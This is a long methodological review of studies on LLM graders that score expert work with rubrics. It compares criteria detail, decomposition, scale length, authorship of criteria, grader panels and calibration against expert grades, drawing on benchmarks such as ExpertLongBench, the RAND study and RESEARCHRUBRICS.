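The best single replacement, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 0.88 across ten tasks. But these figures use GPT-4o's scores as the reference, so they measure agreement among LLMs. The low correlations in law mean that GPT-4o's good agreement with chemists and biologists can't replace a check by lawyers, although those correlations don't prove that GPT-4o was wrong in law.

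### Covering an item without getting it right

The latest version of *ExpertLongBench* tests 15 models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average F1 of 33.4 out of 100. Newer models have since replaced it and would probably score higher. The more lasting finding concerns the difference between including the required information and getting it right. CLEAR can measure both, because the extraction step shows whether a document has anything at all on an item. GPT-4o's results on five of the tasks illustrate the gap:

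| Task | Items covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of fact | 99.6% | 6.2 |
| Summaries of civil-rights cases | 93.4% | 13.2 |
| Clinical notes | 92.6% | 25.3 |
| Descriptions of molecules | 75.2% | 34.5 |
| Summaries of company reporting | 65.0% | 35.7 |

GPT-4o wrote something on nearly every item in the statements of fact, but almost none of it fully matched the experts' documents. A checklist of "Does it mention...?" questions would have given these statements almost full marks, just as such a checklist rewards the Mill Road report for mentioning the bridge. The strict comparison overstates the gap because it counts mostly correct entries as wrong, but strictness alone probably doesn't explain the drop from 99.6% to 6.2%.

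Within most tasks, documents that covered more items tended to have a higher F1, but the relationship was weak. For the summaries of company reporting, it was negative. The developers attribute this to the source documents, which suggest what to include but contain so much information that models can't tell what matters most to investors and other stakeholders.

The scoring method may also be part of the reason. Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, covered only 19.9% of the items in these summaries, yet CLEAR counted 50.6% of its items as fully correct. That is possible only if CLEAR counted many items as correct because both the model and the expert left them blank. Leaving an item blank is right when a company has disclosed nothing on the subject. But a model can also earn these points by writing very little, so a high F1 on this task doesn't necessarily mean the summary is useful.

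### Criteria that the instructor keeps private

A grader's checklist may also be incomplete because the expert hasn't shared all the criteria. *ExpertLongBench* tests this with essays from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students wrote a persuasive letter about a rise in San Francisco's minimum wage that could lead businesses to automate. They had to explain the economic effects of the wage increase and argue against either a tax or a ban on automation.

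The students saw only a general rubric. The instructor also had a private one with 20 specific items, such as whether the essay identified the change from a non-binding to a binding price floor. (A minimum wage is binding only if it is above the market wage. Below that, it has no effect.) Teachers often keep such a detailed rubric private because it would give away much of the answer.

Each LLM received the public requirements and the course syllabus, but not the private rubric, and had to write feedback on the essay. The instructor or a teaching assistant had already written feedback using the private rubric. GPT-4o converted that feedback into a yes or no for each private item, according to whether it pointed out a fault. The benchmark then compared the LLM's feedback with these answers. Papernotes gives the following results from the latest version:

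| Model | F1 on the private criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.9 |
| o3 | 43.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7 |

For the older models, the main problem was omission. When GPT-4o pointed out a fault on the private list, the instructor had usually pointed it out too (70.4% precision), but GPT-4o missed most of the faults that the instructor raised (28.9% recall). This resembles the superficial feedback in other studies.

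GPT-5's score is nearly twice GPT-4o's, so a stronger model can infer more of an unwritten standard from a syllabus. GPT-5's score might also understate how many faults it noticed. If an instructor saw a fault but didn't write it down, the benchmark treats the essay as free of that fault, and a model that mentions it loses precision.

When experts' private criteria are written down, the obvious remedy is to include them in the grader's prompt. But *Feedback-to-Rubrics* describes these criteria as often tacit and undocumented, and proposes inferring them from the comments experts leave in the margins of documents. This could recover standards that experts apply regularly but wouldn't think to list.

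### What a checklist cannot capture

Even a complete list of an expert's usual criteria covers only the errors someone anticipated. Suppose the Mill Road report counted injuries up to December in the first year but only up to October in the second. None of the four questions would expose this error, even if the grader answered them all correctly. An extra question such as "Is there any other serious error?" would leave the grader to find the problem without a complete inventory, which is what made a similar question work in the security experiment.

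Fixed weights also can't fully express how serious a fault is, because that depends on the report. Ignoring a change in traffic ruins the Mill Road analysis because traffic fell by 40%. If it had fallen by 1%, the same omission would hardly matter, and an engineer might not mention it. The labels in *Xpertbench* can mark a criterion as essential for a particular task, which is better than weighting everything equally, but whoever assigns the label hasn't seen the report. Failing a report for any "no" makes minor faults count as much as serious ones and lets small error rates on individual questions add up.

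Experts may also agree on every answer and still disagree about gravity, as the Thai bar examiners did over the missing citation.

Finally, a report can pass every checklist question and still not work as a whole. Its findings may be accurate and its recommendations sensible, but the recommendations may address a different problem from the findings. CLEAR is especially likely to miss this kind of fault because it reduces each document to a list of entries before comparing them. Two case summaries with the same facts would produce nearly the same list even if one told the events in a confusing order. The loss of context may be one reason graders in some trials, including RAND's, did better with a single rubric than with separate criteria.

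Some benchmarks score the report as a whole separately. *DEER*, a test of AI-written expert reports, includes structural coherence as one of its seven dimensions. A checklist can also include a question such as "Do the recommendations follow from the findings?" But to answer it, the grader has to read the entire report and weigh its parts against each other, which is the kind of broad judgment the other questions were meant to make unnecessary.

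## Comparisons of short, detailed and decomposed rubrics

Rubric granularity covers four separate choices: how many criteria the rubric has, how much it says about each, how many points the scale has, and whether the grader judges the criteria together or in separate calls. For the report on Mill Road, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | "Is the analysis sound?" | Four questions about figures, other changes, conclusion and scope |
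| Detail in each criterion | "Soundness" | "Soundness: the conclusion allows for anything else that changed, such as traffic" |
| Points on the scale | Yes or no | 0 to 100 |
| Calls | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion |

Many studies change several parts of the grading setup at once. For example, replacing a 1-to-6 score with ten yes/no questions, each asked in a separate call, adds criteria and calls but shortens the scale. If agreement with experts then rises or falls, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

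### RAND's comparison of five methods

In the RAND study, published in April 2026, Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a rubric:

- single rubric, where the grader receives the benchmark's own rubric in one prompt and gives one score;
- metaprompting, where an LLM first rewrites the rubric with more explicit rules, a role for the grader and examples;
- list of items, where the grader marks each required item in its own call;
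- criteria decomposition, where OpenAI's o4-mini turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights;
- prompt optimisation, where a program called DSPy tries variants of the prompt and looks for the one with the lowest error on synthetic examples.

Five models did the grading on four sets of work that people had already graded:

| Benchmark | Work | Human grades |
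|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 school essays | Two or three expert graders, 1 to 6 |
| HarmBench | 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests | Three people's yes/no verdicts, added up to 0 to 3 |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers about biology techniques | Average of three biologists, on lists of 1 to 22 items |
| TwistDNA | 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA | One biologist per log, 0 to 6 |

The next table shows the normalised mean absolute error. "Split" means criteria decomposition for the essays and harmful replies, and the list of items for the two biology sets.

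| Grader | Essays: single | Essays: split | Harmful replies: single | Harmful replies: split | Biology answers: single | Biology answers: split | DNA logs: single | DNA logs: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
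| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

The single rubric had the lowest or tied-lowest error of all the methods in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o, decomposition raised the error on essays from 0.119 to 0.155, or from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points on the 1-to-6 scale. GPT-4.1 did about equally well with or without decomposition.

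The biology answers are the main exception. Marking one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and slightly reduced the two mini models' errors, but it raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. All of these changes except Haiku's are small for a set of 48 answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because marking one item at a time raised every model's error on the DNA logs, including the smaller models'.

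RAND's headline figure is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares the five models with two weaker graders, an early Prometheus model and GPT-4.1 nano, which also used a single rubric. The reduction therefore reflects the choice of model, not an advantage over the other four methods. The evidence for the single rubric is in the comparisons within each row of the table, where the differences are mostly smaller.

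### Why decomposition may have failed in the RAND study

The people who built each benchmark wrote its single rubric, while o4-mini wrote the decomposed criteria. A human reviewed these criteria and changed nothing. The comparison is therefore between a human-written rubric and a model's version of it, as well as between one score and several.

The weights also came from synthetic data. GPT-4.1 wrote 85 practice essays, o4-mini checked their scores, and a program chose the weights that gave the lowest error on those essays. With two criteria of three subcriteria each, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.090 on synthetic essays like these and 0.142 on real ones. Haiku's rose from 0.110 to 0.180. Dev and colleagues conclude that the method overfitted, meaning that it fitted the weights to peculiarities of the synthetic essays that real ones don't share.

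The number of criteria seems to have mattered less. When GPT-4.1 mini graded the synthetic essays with o4-mini's criteria, the error was 0.093 with four subcriteria and 0.086 with sixteen, and the seven versions in between showed no trend.

Decomposing the rubric raised the error most on HarmBench, by at least 70% for every model. This may be because a single fact can determine the score there. A reply that refuses a harmful request scores 0, however clear or detailed it is, but a weighted sum can still give it points for other qualities. A weighted sum could hide a fatal error in a professional report in the same way.

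Metaprompting did even worse on HarmBench, with errors of 0.436 to 0.524. Four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437, so the rewritten rubric may have pushed them towards the same few scores. On essays, metaprompting did about as well as the original rubric for four of the models. The HarmBench result therefore looks more like the effect of one bad rewrite than of longer rubrics in general.

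All five graders were non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because they were slower, more expensive and harder to run reproducibly. A reasoning model could work through a long rubric step by step within one call, which might make separate calls less useful, but the study didn't include one to test this. Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric by default, and the list of items only for small models or long lists, after checking it against the single rubric.

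### One call or several

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria the same and changed only how the grader received them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded school essays on traits such as organisation and word choice, and answered yes/no questions about whether chatbot answers had followed their instructions. The table shows Kendall's correlation between the models' scores and human scores. The essay figures are averages over 13 sets of trait scores from three assignments.

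| Work and grader | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, plus examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

For the instructions, the graders leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions in one call. Their answers were much closer to the human answers when each question had its own call. This bias is a serious risk for checklists, since a grader that defaults to "yes" will pass reports with fatal errors.

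For the essays, the effect was small and depended on the model. Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of the 13 sets of scores. GPT-4o did better on six and worse on four. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a grader's early verdicts influence its later ones when it gives them all in one call. This fits Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls reduced the halo effect.

Adding examples and context to separate calls helped GPT-4o on every set of essay scores. The largest gain was for writing conventions on one assignment, where the correlation rose from 0.362 to 0.472. Llama improved on two sets and got worse on three. Neither model gained much on the instructions, perhaps because the examples there came with different yes/no questions from the ones the grader had to answer. The essay examples had the same assignment and rubric as the essays being graded.

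More examples weren't always better. Some of the rubrics for giving essays an overall score originally included 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.437 to 0.387 on one assignment and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on a third. The original examples included explanations of their scores for the first two assignments but not for the third, so the benefit may have come from the explanations.

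### How much to say about each criterion

Longer descriptions added almost nothing for the strongest grader in Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They tested three levels of instruction on eight datasets of summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems. The first prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The second also named the criterion, such as "logicality", and the third defined it and described what earned each score. The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores:

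| Grader | Quality only | Named criterion | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo got nearly all of its improvement from the criterion's name alone. The two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained much more from the full description. Detail also helped more when the criterion was unusual. On one set of stories, which people had rated partly for qualities such as surprise, the average correlation rose from 0.262 with the name alone to 0.318 with the full description.

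A general model can probably apply a criterion like "fluency" without a detailed definition, but it is less likely to apply "adequate reasoning" as a particular licensing board intends. The datasets mostly concerned general writing, so the result for GPT-4 Turbo doesn't show that professional rubrics need no detail. In the Thai bar examination, the missing detail was how many points to deduct for an omitted citation, which a grader couldn't have inferred from the word "reasoning".

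The effect of a more detailed rubric can depend on the number of criteria. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays, using either the full rubric or little more than the trait names and the scale. For essays with a single overall score, the full rubric helped all five models. The quadratic weighted kappa of the best grader, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 0.533 to 0.601.

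For essays with several trait scores, the short prompt usually did better. On a set with six traits, the same model's kappa fell from 0.321 with the short prompt to 0.235 with the full rubric, which had 30 paragraphs, one for each of five levels of every trait. On a set with three traits, it fell from 0.414 to 0.394. Across the five models and both sets, the short prompt won seven of ten comparisons, lost two and tied one. The long descriptions may have overloaded the graders, since the prompt listed all the traits together. Kucia and colleagues didn't test whether putting each description in its own prompt would have helped.

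### Human examples and model elaboration

The content of added detail can matter more than its length. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of adding detail to criteria for long research reports. Its benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The paper calls these writers experts. They had strong science or technical backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in each question's subject. Nine annotators checked reports from three AI research systems against the criteria.

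In one test, people added short examples to the criteria, such as a policy or study that would satisfy them. In the other, an LLM expanded and rephrased the criteria with its own qualifications and examples. The table shows agreement between human annotators and the LLM grader as macro F1, for verdicts of "satisfied" or "not satisfied":

| Reports by | Human criteria without examples | Human criteria with examples | Criteria expanded by an LLM |
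|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The human examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, while the LLM's elaboration lowered it by 19 to 22, almost to the level of guessing. Sharma and colleagues think the elaboration changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The annotators probably judged the reports by the original wording, in which case the grader was applying a different standard from theirs. This resembles the security experiment, where model-written checks required advice that the task hadn't asked for.

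The result is strong evidence against assuming that a longer criterion is a clearer one. The experiment tested one way of expanding the criteria, so other LLM rewrites may do less damage. A human could also have reviewed the new versions and removed the additions that changed their meaning.

Criteria can also be made more detailed by tailoring them to a particular question. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared four levels of detail on HealthBench: no criteria, five general ones such as "accuracy", 37 criteria for common situations, and physicians' criteria for each conversation. Qwen graders told good replies from bad ones best when using the conversation-specific criteria. The coarse criteria caused many ties because both replies satisfied them.

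The test made this outcome likely. Physicians wrote the good replies, while an LLM wrote the bad ones by following criteria from unrelated conversations. A bad reply could therefore be accurate and clear but miss what the patient needed, and specific criteria detect that kind of failure. The experiment shows that specific criteria catch irrelevant answers, but it did not test how well they distinguish between two relevant reports when one contains a subtle mistake.

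### How many points the scale should have

Yes/no grading can't give partial credit to a report that partly meets a criterion. Sharma and colleagues compared it with grading that adds a third level, "partially satisfied". Agreement between people and three LLM graders was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity.

Much of this gain may come from how the scores were calculated. The two-level version counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed any disagreement between those two verdicts. Random guessing also gets a higher macro F1 with fewer levels. If all verdicts were equally common, it would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, a difference almost as large as the reported gain. So the comparison doesn't show that a grader judges better when it has only two options.

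A two-level scale can also hide a difference in strictness. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM graders and expert annotators checked the same criteria. When the experts judged a criterion unmet, the LLMs agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were stricter than the experts about whether a criterion was satisfied. According to the paper, this is likely because experts and LLMs treated partial fulfilment differently. An expert might accept a Mill Road report that allows for the bridge closure but doesn't calculate its effect, while a literal grader might reject it. A rubric can settle such cases by stating how much a report must do to meet the criterion.

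For numerical scores, the range affects agreement too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the LLMs' average was:

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
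| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but not for chatbot answers or sentence similarity. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the ranking of the scales within each one is uncertain. The raters could also use fractions on every scale, which made 3.5 out of 5 as precise as 7 out of 10. The experiment therefore mainly tested the range of numbers rather than the number of steps. The students weren't domain experts.

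Agreement varies far more between tasks than between scales. Changing the scale from 0–10 to 0–5 raised agreement on news summaries by 0.12, but agreement was at least 0.32 higher on sentence similarity than on summaries, whichever scale was used. In the radiology study, no scale length was best for every criterion.

### One overall score or several

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 grades better with an analytic rubric than without any criteria. Two English tutors, with 5 and 8 years of experience, scored 96 short essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, without knowing what kind of AI feedback each writer had received. The weighted kappa between GPT-4.1's total scores and the tutors' was 0.88 when GPT-4.1 used the tutors' rubric and 0.76 when it had no criteria.

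This is a clear gain from a rubric with only four criteria. But agreement on the separate criteria was lower than on the total, ranging from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use. Errors on separate criteria can cancel out, so the total may be reliable enough to rank essays even though the separate scores are poor guides to what needs fixing.

The same rubric also did less well on a larger set of 640 essays by learners of English, where GPT-4.1's kappa with a different group of expert raters was 0.68 for the total score and 0.52 for content. Bai and colleagues didn't grade this set without the rubric, so we can't tell whether its advantage persisted.

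*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student responses in economics and medical education, also found good agreement on separate criteria. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with an LLM didn't lower the group's agreement. But the best set-up varied, and the paper recommends checking each task and criterion against human ratings before use. Agreement was also mostly high on the overall score, which was the sum of the criterion scores. No human had given an overall score directly, so that result can't show how well an LLM would match an expert's overall impression.

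Comparisons between holistic and analytic scoring often differ in more than the type of score. Kucia and colleagues found higher agreement on overall scores than on trait scores, but the two came from different essays, writers and raters. Huynh and colleagues used both kinds of human score on the same chatbot answers. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for the share of yes/no questions answered "yes", even with separate calls. This is better evidence for the overall score, but each figure compares GPT-4o with a different human standard. The gap may exist only because people were more consistent when they gave overall scores.

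The same study found that the effect varied between essay assignments. On the assignment with the most complicated holistic rubric, GPT-4o's overall score had a correlation of 0.437, and four of its five trait scores had higher correlations, even in a single call. On the two assignments with simpler rubrics, the overall score had a higher correlation than most trait scores. Huynh and colleagues attribute this difference to rubric complexity. That is plausible, but the three assignments also had different students and raters, so the comparison can't rule out other causes.

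### Why the studies conflict

The results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. RAND measured error, which depends on the level of the scores, while Huynh and colleagues measured correlation, which depends only on their order. A decomposed rubric that makes every score too low could therefore look bad by RAND's measure and good by theirs. CheckEval's gain was in agreement among LLMs, so it doesn't contradict RAND's result.

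Who wrote the criteria explains more than how detailed or decomposed they are. Decomposition did badly in the RAND study, where a model wrote the criteria, and in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* agreement fell sharply when an LLM elaborated the criteria. When Dhole and Agichtein had an LLM write criteria for health conversations without any examples, the results matched physicians' criteria poorly. *PRBench*, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks that uses criteria from experts, reports an average kappa of 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and two experts, and 0.589 between the experts themselves. Small, separate criteria can therefore work well, although these figures measure agreement on individual criteria and don't show that adding up the criterion scores would match an expert's overall grade better than a single rubric would.

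The *RESEARCHRUBRICS* test is the best evidence on rubric authorship because it kept the reports and the original criteria the same. In the RAND study, the number of criteria and the weights changed along with authorship. An LLM could still do well if it split an expert's rubric without adding requirements, but none of these studies tested that step separately.

The effect of a rubric also depends on the strength of the grader, but the direction varies. In the study by Murugadoss and colleagues, full descriptions helped the smallest models most, and the list of items helped the smaller models with biology answers. Yet in the drilling study, structured rubrics could make small models worse. This may be because they had more to handle at once: the drilling rubric put eight weighted criteria in one prompt, while the other two methods gave the grader one criterion or item at a time. The results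 of Kucia and colleagues fit this explanation. Their smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with a full description of one overall score but worse with full descriptions of several traits.

Stronger models need such help less, as long as they are given the grading standard. In Lin's exam study, cheap graders did about as well as expensive ones when they had the official answers and criteria. Without these, the amount of reasoning began to affect the scores.

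A third likely factor, with weaker evidence, is whether the work has definite required elements. A biology answer either mentions a necessary control experiment or doesn't, so an expert's list can cover much of what earns marks. CLEAR relies on similar lists for professional documents. In the RAND study, the list-of-items method's error fell as the lists got longer, although very few questions had more than 16 items. An essay has no comparable list, because a good argument can take many forms and its parts depend on each other.

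But two results from tasks with definite requirements don't fit this pattern. Marking items separately increased the error on the DNA logs, where an agent had to complete a set task, and overall scores had the higher correlation for chatbot answers to instructions. Even when every requirement is clear, adding up the item marks works only if the total reflects how much each requirement matters to the expert.

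## Using expert grades to correct the grader

Expert grades are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have looked for ways to improve LLM graders without them. One idea is to find criteria that the graders disagree on. If five models split on whether a report on a well "explains the health risk adequately", the word "adequately" is probably unclear, and a model can rewrite the criterion.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 divided each rubric into small clauses, and the graders applied them to a practice set. Opus then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, adding examples from the practice set where it could. For comparison, it made the same kind of edits to an equal number of other clauses. Human grades played no part until the final evaluation. On the news summaries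 in SummEval, which three experts had rated, the results were:

| Rubric | Alpha among the five graders | Kendall's correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 but didn't detectably change agreement with the experts, though a small gain or loss is possible (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of conversations, the method had no clear effect on alpha or on agreement with the experts. The HealthBench result is less informative because the edits affected only 15% of the items.

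The disagreement shows that a clause is unclear, but not what the experts meant by it. "Adequately" might require the report to mention the danger to infants, or only to say that the water is unsafe. If the rewritten clause has the wrong meaning, the graders will agree with each other and still be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human grades to decide how to fix them.

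CalibratedRubric, which Han and Kim describe, also needs no human grades but had more success. It removes the criteria on which graders disagree instead of rewriting them, and it raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench. The risk is that it removes a criterion such as "the conclusion is sound", which graders may disagree on because it is difficult to judge, but which may matter most to experts.

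### Panels of graders that share errors

A majority vote of several graders would remove most errors if the graders made them independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven model families. They answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

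effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was 72.0% accurate on this dataset, and its best member was 71.8%. On the other two datasets the best member was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% compared with 77.7% and 91.2% compared with 88.7%. Even when the panel was unanimous, about 9% of its verdicts on the main dataset were wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

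These weren't expert grades, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable. When the annotators split 51 to 49, nine graders that agree with the 49 all count as wrong. A panel's vote also gives some protection against picking a bad grader when a developer has no human labels to identify the best one. Comparing the panel with its best member doesn't measure this advantage.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that models also shared errors when grading work closer to reports, including essays and chatbot answers. They compared the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a model that chooses between fixed answers, with three LLM graders' verdicts on the same items. The graders gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Taking the median of the graders' verdicts never clearly beat the most accurate single grader. A second model therefore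 adds little where the first is confidently wrong, which is where an expert's grade is most useful.

### Graded examples in the prompt

The simplest way to use expert grades is to show some to the LLM grader. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tried this with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic at a British university had marked each essay on seven criteria, and the average overall mark was 66.1 out of 100.

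When the models marked the essays one after another in the same chat, with only the rubric, their average mark was about 7 points too high. Adding the academics' marks to the chat, with or without their written feedback, cut the excess to between about 2 and 5 points. But without any human marks, the models came at least as close when they didn't mark all the essays in one chat. GPT-4o was 1.2 points too high and GPT-5.1 was 3.6 too low. So the human marks mostly offset an error that the long chat had introduced.

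They also didn't restore the spread of marks, which was narrower than the academics' in every condition. Across the conditions, Kay and colleagues estimate that a model would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked 80. Random error in the single human mark probably exaggerates this, but a grader that gives weak and strong essays nearly the same mark does little to help a user tell them apart.

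### Rubrics revised from disagreements

Expert grades can also show what is wrong with a rubric. In the security experiment, 36 labelled reports were enough for a model to find and remove a requirement that had caused good work to fail. Besides grading reports, experts can look at a grade they disagree with and explain what the rubric got wrong.

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. In three workshops, pairs of teaching experts compared an LLM grader's scores with their own opinions of the chatbot's answers. Where the two differed, they clarified the wording of the criteria, adjusted the scales and added context.

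The experts made only minor edits because the team couldn't rerun the grader during the workshop to show what a change did. Grading by hand was also tedious. The experts had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason for each, so the developers took over much of the work. This was one small team, but both problems seem likely elsewhere. Experts have a reason to try bigger changes to the criteria when they can see the new grades immediately, and their limited time is better spent on reports where their grades differ from the grader's.

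### Borrowing experts' criteria from similar work

Experts may already have written criteria for similar work. In the RubricRAG method, Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B write criteria for a health conversation after reading physicians' criteria for the 20 most similar conversations in a collection. For the household well, the model would similarly read what specialists had required of earlier reports on wells with too much nitrate.

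A smaller model then graded answers to 300 conversations, once with the generated criteria and once with the physicians' own. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of scores:

| Source of the criteria | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model without examples | 0.426 |
| Model with random examples of physicians' criteria | 0.466 |
| Model trained on physicians' criteria | 0.457 |
| Model with examples from similar conversations | 0.545 |

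Retrieval also reduced the share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed, from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria that matched none of the physicians', from 56% to 42%. But it led the model to write more duplicate criteria. A typical pair rewarded an answer for recommending transfer to a hospital and penalised it for not doing so, which counts the same point twice.

The same LLM graded with both sets of criteria, so the correlation measures how similar the two sets of grades were, not how closely either matched a physician's grades. Even the best method left two-fifths of the physicians' criteria without a close match. Retrieved criteria are therefore better used as a first draft for an expert to edit than used without supervision.

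### Nine experts and a model trained to copy each one

A grader can also learn from one person's grades. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to reproduce the scores of nine individual experts. Three worked in language-technology research and six in the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years of experience. They had scored patent-based business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The experts later answered a questionnaire about their backgrounds, their criteria and their reasons for some of the scores.

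The study compared four approaches:

- a prompt with no information about the expert;
- a prompt with a few proposals that the expert had scored;
- training on the expert's scores with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters;
- model editing with AlphaEdit, a technique for inserting facts into a model by changing selected parameters, here used to insert a description of the expert.

The table shows how often the model's score exactly matched the expert's. The last column shows the change when the editing also included the expert's stated criteria.

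| Expert | No examples | Graded examples | Training | Editing, background only | Effect of adding criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0.0 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 |
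| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 |
| Average | 16.1% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 29.4% | −3.2 |

Graded examples raised accuracy for all nine experts, and training raised it further for six of them. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven, and also adding the experts' explanations of their example scores still left seven below the background-only result. Even the best approach for each expert matched fewer than half of the scores, though exact agreement counts a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss.

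The published percentages suggest that the test sets were small and differed in size. For expert C, the results with no examples and with editing (2.33% and 23.26%) fit 1 and 10 correct scores out of 43, while the results with graded examples and with training (10.91% and 29.09%) fit 6 and 16 out of 55. If the approaches were tested on different proposals, some of the gain from graded examples may come from easier ones, although it is hard to explain a gain for all nine experts that way alone. By the same arithmetic, six of the seven losses from stated criteria are one to three scores each, and only expert G's loss, about 8 scores out of 60, is substantial.

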